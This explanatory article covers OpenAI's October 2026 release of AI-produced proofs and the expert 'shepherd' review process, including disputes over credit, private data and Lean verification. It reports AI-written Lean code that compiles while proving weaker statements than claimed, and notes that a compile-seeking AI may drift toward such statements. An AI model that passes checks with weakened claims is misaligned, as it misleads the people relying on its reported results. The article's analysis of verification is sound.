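# OpenAI's expert "shepherd" process for releasing its October 2026 science results

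## The three results and what it takes to check a computer-verified proof

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced three scientific results that its AI models had produced, one each in mathematics, computer science and physics. It tried a new way of publishing them, asking outside experts, whom it called shepherds, to organise groups that would understand and check the results, and to advise the company on how to release them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "raw research data" that still had to be turned into scientific understanding.

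The experts gave different advice. The mathematics and computer science texts went public at once. The physics committee, five physicists and mathematicians under the Nobel laureate David Gross, withheld its material while checking it, which critics found slow and secretive. In their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) answered that they had a responsibility to check an important claim before distributing it, but they also stopped delaying release.

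A computer had verified all three proofs before the announcement, so the dispute is about what people still had to check, and whether they had to check it before everyone else could see the proofs.

### What the three results establish

The mathematics result is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can focus very strongly at one place and moment, but according to the conjecture, the most extreme focusing must be brief, and at a typical moment the focusing is much weaker than in the worst case. Local smoothing implies the Kakeya conjecture in geometry, which concerns sets of points that contain a line segment of length one in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but according to the Kakeya conjecture, its dimension cannot be lower than that of the space around it.

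Guth, Wang and Zhang proved the local smoothing conjecture in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's proof covers local smoothing in every dimension, which implies Kakeya in every dimension. The main new tool in the proof is an auxiliary differential equation, according to a Chinese-language report by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*.

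The computer science result concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. A formula lists conditions on *n* true-or-false variables, each involving three of them (for example, *x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true). The problem is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. In 1999, building on work with Francis Zane, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that there is a constant *c* above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). OpenAI's models found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*, so ETH is false.

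ETH was of interest mainly because hundreds of papers had used it to argue that other problems are hard. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that those arguments lose their support, but the problems may still be hard. For instance, the new algorithm does not speed up solving the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. It also does not settle whether P equals NP.

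The physics result is a proof that a theory "exists". In 1954 Yang and Mills wrote down a type of theory that turned out to describe every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists work with it through well-tested approximations and simulations, but nobody had shown that the exact theory behind the approximations is a consistent mathematical object, with axioms that provably make sense. *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a physicist's account for lay readers from 4 gravitons, uses "exists" in this sense.

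Pure quantum Yang–Mills theory describes force-carrying fields without matter. For the strong nuclear force, that means gluons interacting with one another, with no quarks. OpenAI's proof establishes that this theory exists in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. The company also claims results for quantum chromodynamics, which adds the quarks, and for a "completion" of the Standard Model of particle physics. The Standard Model itself cannot be extended down to arbitrarily short distances, so the proof instead covers the simplest grand unified theory (a theory that merges the three forces into one) that contains the Standard Model's force fields and matter particles, as 杨 explains. A proof that such a theory exists mathematically is not evidence that nature follows it.

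The Millennium Prize problem on Yang–Mills theory asks for a proof that the theory exists and that it has a mass gap, meaning that the lightest particle it allows has a mass above zero. The October result establishes only that the theory exists.

### How Lean checks a proof

OpenAI's models produced each proof in both ordinary mathematical prose and Lean. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians.

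Formalising a theorem in Lean begins with definitions. Many of these come from Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. The author defines whatever Mathlib lacks, then writes the formal statement, which is the theorem expressed in terms of those definitions. The author then writes the proof, but rarely spells out every logical step. Instead, the author writes short commands called tactics, which run small programs that find the steps and assemble them into a single object, the proof term. A program called the kernel then checks that the proof term is a proof of the formal statement.

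The kernel is the only one of these programs a reader has to trust. If a faulty tactic or a language model produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. The kernel checks every proof the same way, regardless of who or what produced it.

This makes Lean attractive for AI-written mathematics, which now arrives in quantities no referee could read. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can pack, took people about 20 work-years and ran to some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. For local smoothing and for ETH, OpenAI had the Lean version one day after the prose version. People can know that a theorem holds without reading all those lines, provided that the definitions and the formal statement are right.

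### Four tests for AI-written Lean code

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the Xena blog, addressed that proviso in a post of 12 November, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The post gives four questions to ask about any Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it, before believing that it proves what people say it proves. Buzzard's main example was OpenAI's release of 722 papers in October, about 45 per cent of which came with some Lean code.

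Buzzard first asks whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. A Lean expert can usually tell by reading it, but there can be a lot to read. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, with no proof attached, relies on over 10,000 lines of new code because Mathlib does not yet have the definitions it needs. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. In the OpenAI release, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

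Then somebody has to compile the code, which means running it through Lean to see whether it passes. An ordinary computer can do this for a small file. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and the check had to wait until the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The third question, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes from the post, is "does the code prove the theorem as stated?" Lean code can compile without proving the theorem. Lean's keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and an author can also add new axioms, including one that asserts the theorem. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", together with code written to trick the user, and recommends checking them with a tool named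 comparator. A reviewer gives comparator the theorem statement in one file, the AI's proof in another, and a short list of permitted axioms. The sample configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permits only Lean's three standard axioms.

Last, the code might exploit a bug in the kernel, as happened in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about a simple rule for generating whole numbers. It contained no "sorry", and the kernel accepted it because of a missing check (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report. More worrying, the same file also got past a week-old copy of an independent kernel through an unrelated bug. Lean has since added four more kernels to its standard distribution (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified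 Kernels*), one of which comes with a formal proof of its own consistency, so a false proof would now have to get past all of them.

Some of the four questions catch problems more often than others. Artificial Wasteland is a website whose Lean files an AI model wrote, and after Buzzard's post the site applied all four questions to its 26 files. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, but they were easy to repair. Thirteen sentences on the site's pages claimed more than the files prove, and another twenty mismatches were waiting for correction. The sample is small and AI agents did the reading, so the exact numbers do not mean much. Still, most of the problems were mismatches between the words and the formal statements, which kernels do not check.

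### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

A toy case makes the problem concrete. Suppose the claim in words is that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. Here is a Lean theorem with a suitable name, adapted from *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*:

```lean
theorem odd_primes (n : ℕ) (h1 : n.Prime) (h2 : n = 4) :
    Odd n := by
  subst h2
  norm_num at h1
```

The text before the last colon gives the conditions: *n* is a natural number, *n* is prime, and *n* equals 4. The conclusion is that *n* is odd. The proof substitutes 4 for *n* and computes that 4 is not prime, which contradicts the condition that *n* is prime. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including that 4 is odd, so the kernel correctly accepts the proof. The theorem is true only because no number meets its conditions, so it covers no primes.

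Anyone would spot "*n* = 4", but a milder restriction is harder to notice. If the theorem instead requires *n* to be a prime greater than 2 and less than 100, it is true and has real content, but it covers only 24 primes, while the claim in words covers infinitely many. A reader who looks only at the last few lines will miss this restriction if it is inside a definition several thousand lines away from the theorem.

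Errors that make a formal statement false are much less dangerous than errors that weaken it. Buzzard gives the example of a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that fails to exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and no honest proof of it will compile. Such an error shows up as soon as somebody tries to prove the statement, whereas weakening the statement only makes a proof easier to find. Buzzard remarks that the best evidence for Axiom's formal statement of the classification is that Axiom's code proves it. That is good evidence that the statement isn't false, but almost no evidence that it isn't too weak. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system whose task is to produce code that compiles may also drift towards the weaker statement.

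Milder mismatches like this are common in practice. One paper in OpenAI's earlier October release announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. The Lean proof on ETH gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper, though that bound still refutes ETH. In the Yang–Mills case, the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to support the claim.

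### What is left for a reviewer

Checking a result like these involves four jobs. A computer can do one of them, which is to check proof validity, meaning whether the Lean code proves its own formal statement. Douglas and colleagues treat this as something a computer settles, and that seems right with up-to-date kernels and a tool like comparator. People still have to find a large enough machine and run the check.

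The statement check compares the formal statement, and every definition it depends on, with the announced result. Douglas and colleagues described this as their main work in their progress report of 3 November. They were comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean version with the prose version. Software can list the definitions a statement depends on, and an AI model can read them and flag what looks wrong. Lean itself cannot do the check because the intended meaning is not in the file. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result is about all possible texts, though, and an expert can often judge a single theorem by reading it.

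Their article also reports that OpenAI's Lean proof in an earlier case, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, did not follow the argument in the company's written paper. The theorem still stands if the formal statement is right. But people will read and learn from the written paper, and its argument has not been checked by machine, so a person still has to referee it.

An attribution check determines whether the text credits the earlier human work it builds on. A kernel can't do this, because it accepts borrowed and new arguments alike. The physics proof, for example, follows an approach developed by the mathematical physicist Tadeusz Bałaban, and only someone who knows that literature can say how much of the construction was already there and whether the paper acknowledges it. A search tool may find possible sources, but it can't judge whether they have been credited fairly.

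The remaining job is exposition, which means explaining the proof so that other people can understand and use it. An AI can draft an explanation, but the explanation succeeds only if people understand it. For the most famous problems, this understanding is close to a formal requirement. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) says the prize rules rest on principles of correctness and "broad acceptance that flows from understanding". People other than the official reviewers can also write the exposition. Within two days of OpenAI making the ETH proof public, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, neither of them a shepherd, had posted simpler versions, and Fortnow told readers of Computational Complexity to start with O'Donnell's.

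## How OpenAI released earlier results, and why mathematicians objected

OpenAI had been announcing AI-produced mathematics in several ways for a year before it appointed any shepherds. One proof went to outside mathematicians before the announcement, and that release went well. The other releases led to disputes over novelty, credit, private data and readability. By the end of September 2026, the mathematicians OpenAI had consulted were asking it to stop testing advanced problems on its private models.

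### The Erdős claims

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a public database of them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 had solved ten of the problems. Within days Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", explaining that the model had only found solutions that were already published, and Weil deleted the post.

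Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it isn't a discovery. Someone who knew the literature needed to check the claim, and evidently nobody did until it was public.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled another Erdős question, the unit-distance problem. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat surface. With nine points, a straight row gives eight pairs and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. Erdős showed in 1946 that a much finer grid, with carefully chosen spacing, does slightly better, because points several grid steps apart can then be one unit apart. It gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *c*. The exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows, so the number of pairs grows only a little faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement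 does essentially better. OpenAI's model refuted the conjecture by finding a family of arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

This time outside mathematicians saw the proof before the public did. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI's team had the result about two weeks before the article appeared. In the meantime, mathematicians who had objected to OpenAI's earlier claims verified the proof, as NDTV reported, and Bloom put his name to a companion paper. The combinatorialist Noga Alon, quoted on OpenAI's page *Accelerating scientific discovery*, called the solution "an outstanding achievement" and found the answer surprising. OpenAI chose to publish Alon's praise, but Bloom's name on the companion paper is harder to discount because he had rebutted the previous claim.

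The simple procedure suited a single proof that a few specialists could read in two weeks, but OpenAI did not use it again for its next big result.

### Navier–Stokes: reporters first

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that according to the equations the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can.

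Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had already spent almost a year on related problems, relying heavily on Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Drawing on a statement by Buckmaster, Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the pair had a breakthrough on 15 August and that rumours began to spread.

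OpenAI's account begins on 1 September, when its staff heard rumours that somebody had resolved two Millennium Prize problems. They set their newest internal model to work on all the open ones. About 10,000 AI agents ran at once and found a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version. The company put the cost in the millions of dollars.

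On Monday 7 September Buckmaster and Alpöge hurriedly posted their own results on three related sets of equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. They included Lean code that anyone could run. OpenAI presented its proof the next day on a call with reporters. The Next Web complained in *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* that the company had not published the proof and that Buckmaster had not seen it. But OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), dated the same day as the call, links to both a write-up and the Lean code, so the public delay was probably a matter of hours. Still, reporters heard and wrote about a historic proof before independent mathematicians could read it.

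#### Credit and private work

Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and then used the same method to finish the larger problem. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this, telling reporters, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof," according to Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Bubeck said that the model had solved the Euler problem by a completely different method. But the full Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's.

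OpenAI acknowledges that rumours prompted its effort, and Buckmaster says the company sent its first prompt only after hearing of the pair's work. They disagree about whether OpenAI received anything beyond that news. The similarity of the methods doesn't settle the question, because both proofs draw on an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over the previous few years. A model could have used their papers to arrive at similar methods independently.

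The harder question is whether OpenAI's model used private data. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex, and Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, which does not rule out training on it. Buckmaster says he asked again about training and got no answer.

OpenAI later addressed both, writing that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before publication and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But in a passage that Willison quotes, the company said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It considered this unlikely, and pointed out that the two Euler results were different theorems, since only one involves an external force.

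Nobody outside OpenAI can check any of this. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treated whether researchers can safely use a frontier lab's tools on unpublished discoveries as the central question. OpenAI's answer of "unlikely" may not be good enough for a mathematician deciding whether to paste a half-finished proof into Codex.

OpenAI and Buckmaster also argued about authorship. OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write a paper about OpenAI's result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor. OpenAI says it offered a simultaneous release and a joint announcement that recognised the pair's priority. Buckmaster says he was pressured in calls on 6 September and took some remarks as threats to his career. OpenAI disputes his description, and The Next Web found no independent account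 of the calls.

#### What exactly had OpenAI proved?

Readers who examined the Lean code became concerned that Lean had verified a weaker claim than the one in OpenAI's written text. *Science* reported this concern, and Pearl (2026) recalled it in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* when the shepherds' results came out. Howlett's first report had said that verification in Lean "all but guarantees" a proof's correctness, which is fair only for the formal statement.

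Experts then objected to the very specific external force that OpenAI's proof applies to make the fluid blow up. The official prize statement, written by Charles Fefferman in 2000, explicitly allows such a force in option "C", but most specialists care about the case without one, where the blow-up has to come from the fluid itself. On 17 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without its contrived force, as Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considers the prize problem settled but says that "the most important problem is unsolved".

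OpenAI was entitled to say it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, because it had solved the version the Clay Mathematics Institute posed. But a specialist in fluid dynamics could have told the company beforehand what the result did and did not resolve. Instead, readers heard in the second week of September that AI had solved Navier–Stokes, and didn't learn until two weeks later that the version most experts cared about was still open.

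### The advisory group asks OpenAI to stop

By 22 September, nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. OpenAI responded by approaching several prominent mathematicians about an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to form an independent group instead, and invited others to join. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Melanie Matchett Wood and the physicist Edward Witten.

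According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a new model that began training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September. The pace had surprised the company's own mathematicians, who were discussing how to tell the rest of the field. AGMAI's first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing these results.

The members take no payment from AI companies and have no power over them. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) acknowledged that the labs could ignore the group or use its words for publicity. But Hairer thought that recent releases had combined "abject levels of scholarship" with very little effort at presentation, and that mathematicians could hardly complain about this if they refused to say how to do better. A commenter, Jerome Buzzi, was unconvinced, writing that OpenAI could easily have hired academic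 mathematicians to help it meet academic standards if it had been at all interested.

AGMAI published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September, after collecting more than 600 replies from mathematicians. The group began by protesting that some labs were testing advanced problems on models that other researchers could not use. It wrote, "we do not endorse this practice", and asked the labs to stop.

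Mathematicians objected partly because they expect a paper's author to understand the argument, check it, take responsibility for it, and travel to give talks and answer questions. With an AI-produced proof, the person who typed the prompt may be unable to do any of this. AGMAI still wanted labs to release significant results "as soon as possible", but it wanted them to be responsible for making sure that people came to understand those results.

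Under the recommendations for proofs that nobody yet understood, labs should search the literature thoroughly and cite whoever first introduced an idea, even if the model had found it independently. They should have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. They should publish each result with the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, and the time and estimated cost of the computation. For a large release, they should also explain how they chose the problems and say how many comparable ones their models had failed to solve.

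The group also wanted labs to pay for the work of understanding without controlling it, with existing nonprofit institutions deciding which efforts to fund. It strongly advised against using mathematical results to market models.

### 6 October: hundreds of papers at once

A week later OpenAI put its results online all at once. In an announcement summarised in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said that almost every result came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate that this computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result, compared with millions of dollars for Navier–Stokes.

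The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, the figures Fortnow (2026) gave the next morning in *Open No More*. Buzzard also counted 722 manuscripts in November. Fortnow wrote 712 in a later post, which looks like a slip, because the three papers OpenAI withdrew would not account for a difference of ten. Pearl gives 377 results, as Pearl's outlet, Gizmodo, did when it first reported the release. The reason for the difference is unclear, but OpenAI announced 372.

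OpenAI described the 372 results as either resolving open problems or making substantial progress on them, so "solved" overstates some of them. By OpenAI's classification, the model fully solved 63 per cent of the problems and dealt with special cases of another 27 per cent. The company had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced some result on about 9 per cent and a full solution to about 6 per cent. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported a 45 per cent success rate in an earlier announcement, though the two sets of problems may not be equally difficult.

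Even so, the release included major results, among them a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems, and a faster way to multiply matrices. Fortnow wrote that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) describes leading mathematicians as stunned by a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers.

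Outside experts had not verified the papers as a whole before they appeared. OpenAI dated its paper on matrix multiplication 2 October, four days before the release. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean certificates for 42 per cent of the results, but wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Buzzard later found that some of the Lean code did not state its paper's main theorem.

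By 10 October OpenAI had already withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others. Writing on Xena in November, Buzzard still counted three retractions, all because of a sign error and all in papers without Lean code. Three out of 722 is a very low rate, and Leech and colleagues rightly point out that repairs are normal in this kind of research. But people find errors only in papers they have read, and nobody could have read all 722 carefully in a month.

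OpenAI had followed some of AGMAI's advice and ignored the rest:

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
| No more testing of advanced problems on proprietary models | Published results from an unreleased internal model |
| Prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Provided both for ten results |
| The number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve | Disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 |
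| Formal proofs as far as possible | Provided complete Lean certificates for about two results in five |
| A repository that no AI lab controls, with a record of changes | Used its own GitHub repository, with a record of changes |
| Proofs written like conventional papers | Published papers whose writing drew widespread complaints |

OpenAI disclosed its failures, which companies seldom do. But it's hard to see why it provided prompts for only ten results, since doing so would have taken much less effort than producing the proofs.

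### Was the mathematics unwelcome, or just badly delivered?

The Association for Human Mathematics, a separate body, published the angriest public response the day after the release. It wrote that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" (AHM, 2026). It called the publication of over 700 files at once a "demonstration of power", said it did not advance mathematics, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It also accused the company of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while disregarding the group's central request.

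The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the first of these complaints was absurd, comparing it to G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested his strange new identities. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) argued that if the relevant mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 results, they would find many new uses for them, some practical. But Aaronson also wrote that the companies' conduct needed to improve, and that mathematicians and computer scientists should keep pressing them.

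Aaronson's defence depends on people understanding the papers, and many readers were complaining that they couldn't. AGMAI had already warned against manuscripts full of "wordy reasoning and non-standard terminology". Fortnow replied to the complaints on 21 October in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). Fortnow wrote that people were talking as though humans had always produced crystal-clear proofs.

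Fortnow had plenty of experience to the contrary. In 1985, as a new graduate student, he spent many hours decoding an early handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad on the switching lemma, now a standard tool for proving that simple circuits cannot compute certain functions. He checked every step, but when he began to present the proof, his adviser, Michael Sipser, asked for the intuition behind it, and Fortnow had none. He found it only years later, when he helped write a different proof. He gave up on fully understanding some other celebrated results, even after hearing their authors give talks about them.

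Bad writing is no reason to dismiss a proof, and proofs often become clearer after the first version. Irit Dinur's later proof of the PCP theorem, another landmark of the field, is much easier to follow than the original. Fortnow also pointed out that a reader who gets stuck can now ask an AI for help.

The comparison with Håstad is imperfect because, although his manuscript was hard to read, he understood it and could answer questions. OpenAI released hundreds of papers, and many had no such person behind them. Fortnow also found that Claude wrote up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model, though it was perhaps not as good at finding them. If a publicly available model could improve the papers, OpenAI could have improved them before release. AGMAI had asked OpenAI to do this a week before they came out, and had said it would be easy.

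### Altman's defence

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the pace of the releases on the podcast *Cheeky Pint*. He said that "humanity deserves fundamental knowledge" and that OpenAI should not be "sitting on a major fundamental science discovery". TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz*, published on 31 October, also reported mixed feelings among researchers. Some called the breakthroughs fantastic, others found the speed of change "psychologically taxing", and academics compared the releases to a "giant bomb".

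AGMAI also wanted prompt release, so Altman's argument, though a good one against hoarding, doesn't answer its complaint. AGMAI objected that OpenAI had run these problems on private models at all, and had then left other people to work out what the results meant and whose ideas they used. A duty to share discoveries doesn't explain why OpenAI kept the prompts for 362 results private. Nor does it help a graduate student whose thesis problem has been solved overnight, though perhaps no way of releasing the results would have.

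The shepherd process, which OpenAI announced on 26 October, dealt with some of these complaints. The company said it did not seek academic credit for its models' discoveries. The shepherds, often people whose work the models had built on, could explain badly written proofs and catch weak formal statements, missing citations and misleading headlines. All of these had caused trouble in the previous twelve months.

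The process could not resolve the dispute over user data, and it did not meet AGMAI's request to stop testing problems on private models, because the new results also came from internal models. The advisory group's recommendations allowed a lab to publish a proof that nobody understood, provided the lab supported the work of understanding it afterwards. A shepherd could instead advise doing that work before publication, which would make everyone else wait for the proof.

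## 26 October 2026: the shepherd plan and its three release routes

OpenAI announced its shepherds in the same post as the three results. It presented the shepherds as an experiment, the latest change to a release process that it kept revising as researchers complained.

### Proofs as raw data

The plan is based on OpenAI's description of its manuscripts as raw research data. A mathematician who publishes a paper normally wants readers to understand why the theorem is true, but raw data only has to be accurate and complete, because somebody else will analyse it. Under the plan, academics do the analysis, while OpenAI supplies the material and helps set up the groups.

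The description fits some readers' experience of the 6 October release. One of that day's papers proves the unique games conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent much of her career trying to prove. That night she texted her husband, Aaronson, that the paper felt "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". The paper came with a Lean certificate, so she had good reason to think the proof was valid, but much of it still made no sense to her.

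Calling a proof raw data is also convenient for OpenAI, since nobody complains that raw data is badly written. But a proof is already an argument, unlike a telescope image, which an astronomer has to interpret, and OpenAI could have worked harder at writing it clearly. The comparison also doesn't settle when to publish. Many scientists want data to be open from the start, yet astronomers often get up to a year of exclusive access to the observations they requested.

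OpenAI also said, in a line that Pearl quotes, that it does not "seek academic credit for the discoveries produced by our internal models". It asked the shepherds to take on much of the work for which an author normally gets credit. The company still got the publicity, since the headlines on 26 and 27 October were about its models.

Giving up credit leaves open who should receive it. If five physicists write up a proof that a model found by following Bałaban's approach, it isn't obvious whose names belong on the paper. According to 杨, the ETH group invited researchers to help organise an open review of the proof and to consider how to assign credit for AI-produced results.

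### How OpenAI chose its experts

OpenAI picked the shepherds itself. Douglas and colleagues on the physics committee write that the company approached them with a claim they "had neither expected nor solicited".

For computer science and physics, it went to people who had worked closely on the problem. Impagliazzo and Paturi, both at the University of California, San Diego, had proposed ETH. The third member of their group, Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had disproved some stronger versions of the hypothesis and used ETH to argue that other problems are hard.

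The physics committee is just as close to its subject, as 杨's summary of OpenAI's reasons shows. Gross shared the 2004 Nobel Prize for discovering that the strong force gets weaker at very short distances. This property, called asymptotic freedom, is also the main mechanism behind a rigorous existence proof. Arthur Jaffe wrote the official statement of the Yang–Mills prize problem with Edward Witten and helped found the Clay Mathematics Institute. Michael Douglas reported on progress towards a solution in 2004 and surveyed the latest work again in early 2026. Igor Klebanov studies confinement, the property that keeps quarks locked inside larger particles, and Nikita Nekrasov is known for exact solutions of generalised Yang–Mills theories.

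These are sensible choices for a statement check. The people who formulated ETH are as well placed as anyone to tell whether a formal theorem really contradicts it, and they had no obvious motive to be lenient with a proof that refuted their own conjecture. Jaffe is similarly well placed to judge whether a Lean definition matches the prize problem.

Attribution is harder to check impartially. The people who know a small field's literature well enough have usually written some of it, so they may be judging whether a text gives enough credit to themselves, their friends or their rivals. Journals have the same problem with referees, and I don't know of a way to avoid it without losing the expertise. But a journal editor can pick referees without asking the author, whereas OpenAI produced the proofs and also chose the people who would examine them.

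OpenAI acknowledged a different problem, which is that choosing the first shepherds "necessarily shapes who gets involved first" and creates an "asymmetry of information". A researcher who sees a new method early can start on follow-up papers before others have seen it. For ETH and local smoothing, any head start was short, because OpenAI had the proofs for ten days at most before publishing them. In physics, the head start continued after the announcement, and nobody outside the group knew how long it would last.

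### What the shepherds could decide

A column in DoNews, which also carried 杨's report, lists the shepherds' jobs: to understand the proof, verify it, explain it in terms people can follow, check which earlier work it cites, and decide how to make the material public. A conscientious referee or a good expositor already does most of this. The exception is deciding on release, since a referee only advises an editor.

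OpenAI says the experts "advised" it, but some of their advice was close to binding. The ETH group asked OpenAI to publish all the raw data and to pay for a conference on what the result means for computer science, and the company agreed to both.

The accounts differ slightly on who decided to hold back the AI-produced physics material. 张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, a Chinese news report, writes that OpenAI decided, on the experts' advice, not to publish for the time being. In the passage Pearl quotes from OpenAI, the committee decided "to hold off on releasing the AI-produced artifacts" and to write the result up instead. Douglas and colleagues call it "our decision" and refer to material whose publication is left to a group like theirs. This is fairly strong evidence that the committee made the decision and OpenAI accepted it.

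OpenAI still chose the problems, ran the models, picked the first experts and published the announcement. The announcement matters most for physics, because on 26 October OpenAI said its model had solved half of a Millennium Prize problem while the committee was still checking whether the formal theorem matched that claim. The shepherds could hold back the proof, but the claim was already public, as the Navier–Stokes claim had briefly been.

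Announcing early still has an advantage, because everyone learns that a proof exists. If OpenAI had kept quiet until the committee finished, a handful of people would have known that a famous problem had been solved while their colleagues kept working on it. Rumours would probably have got out, as they did in August and September. The drawback of announcing early is that newspapers report the company's wording before any expert has had a chance to correct it.

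### Three results, three routes

| Result | Shepherds | Public on 26 October | Held back | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing (mathematics) | Outside experts, not named in press accounts | The model's prose proof and Lean proof, on GitHub | Neither proof | OpenAI, on the experts' advice |
| Refutation of ETH (computer science) | Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams | The model's prose proof and Lean proof, on GitHub | Neither proof | The shepherds asked for full release and OpenAI agreed |
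| Existence of Yang–Mills theory and quantum chromodynamics (physics) | Gross, Douglas, Jaffe, Klebanov and Nekrasov | OpenAI's description of the result | All the proofs, in prose and in Lean | The committee |

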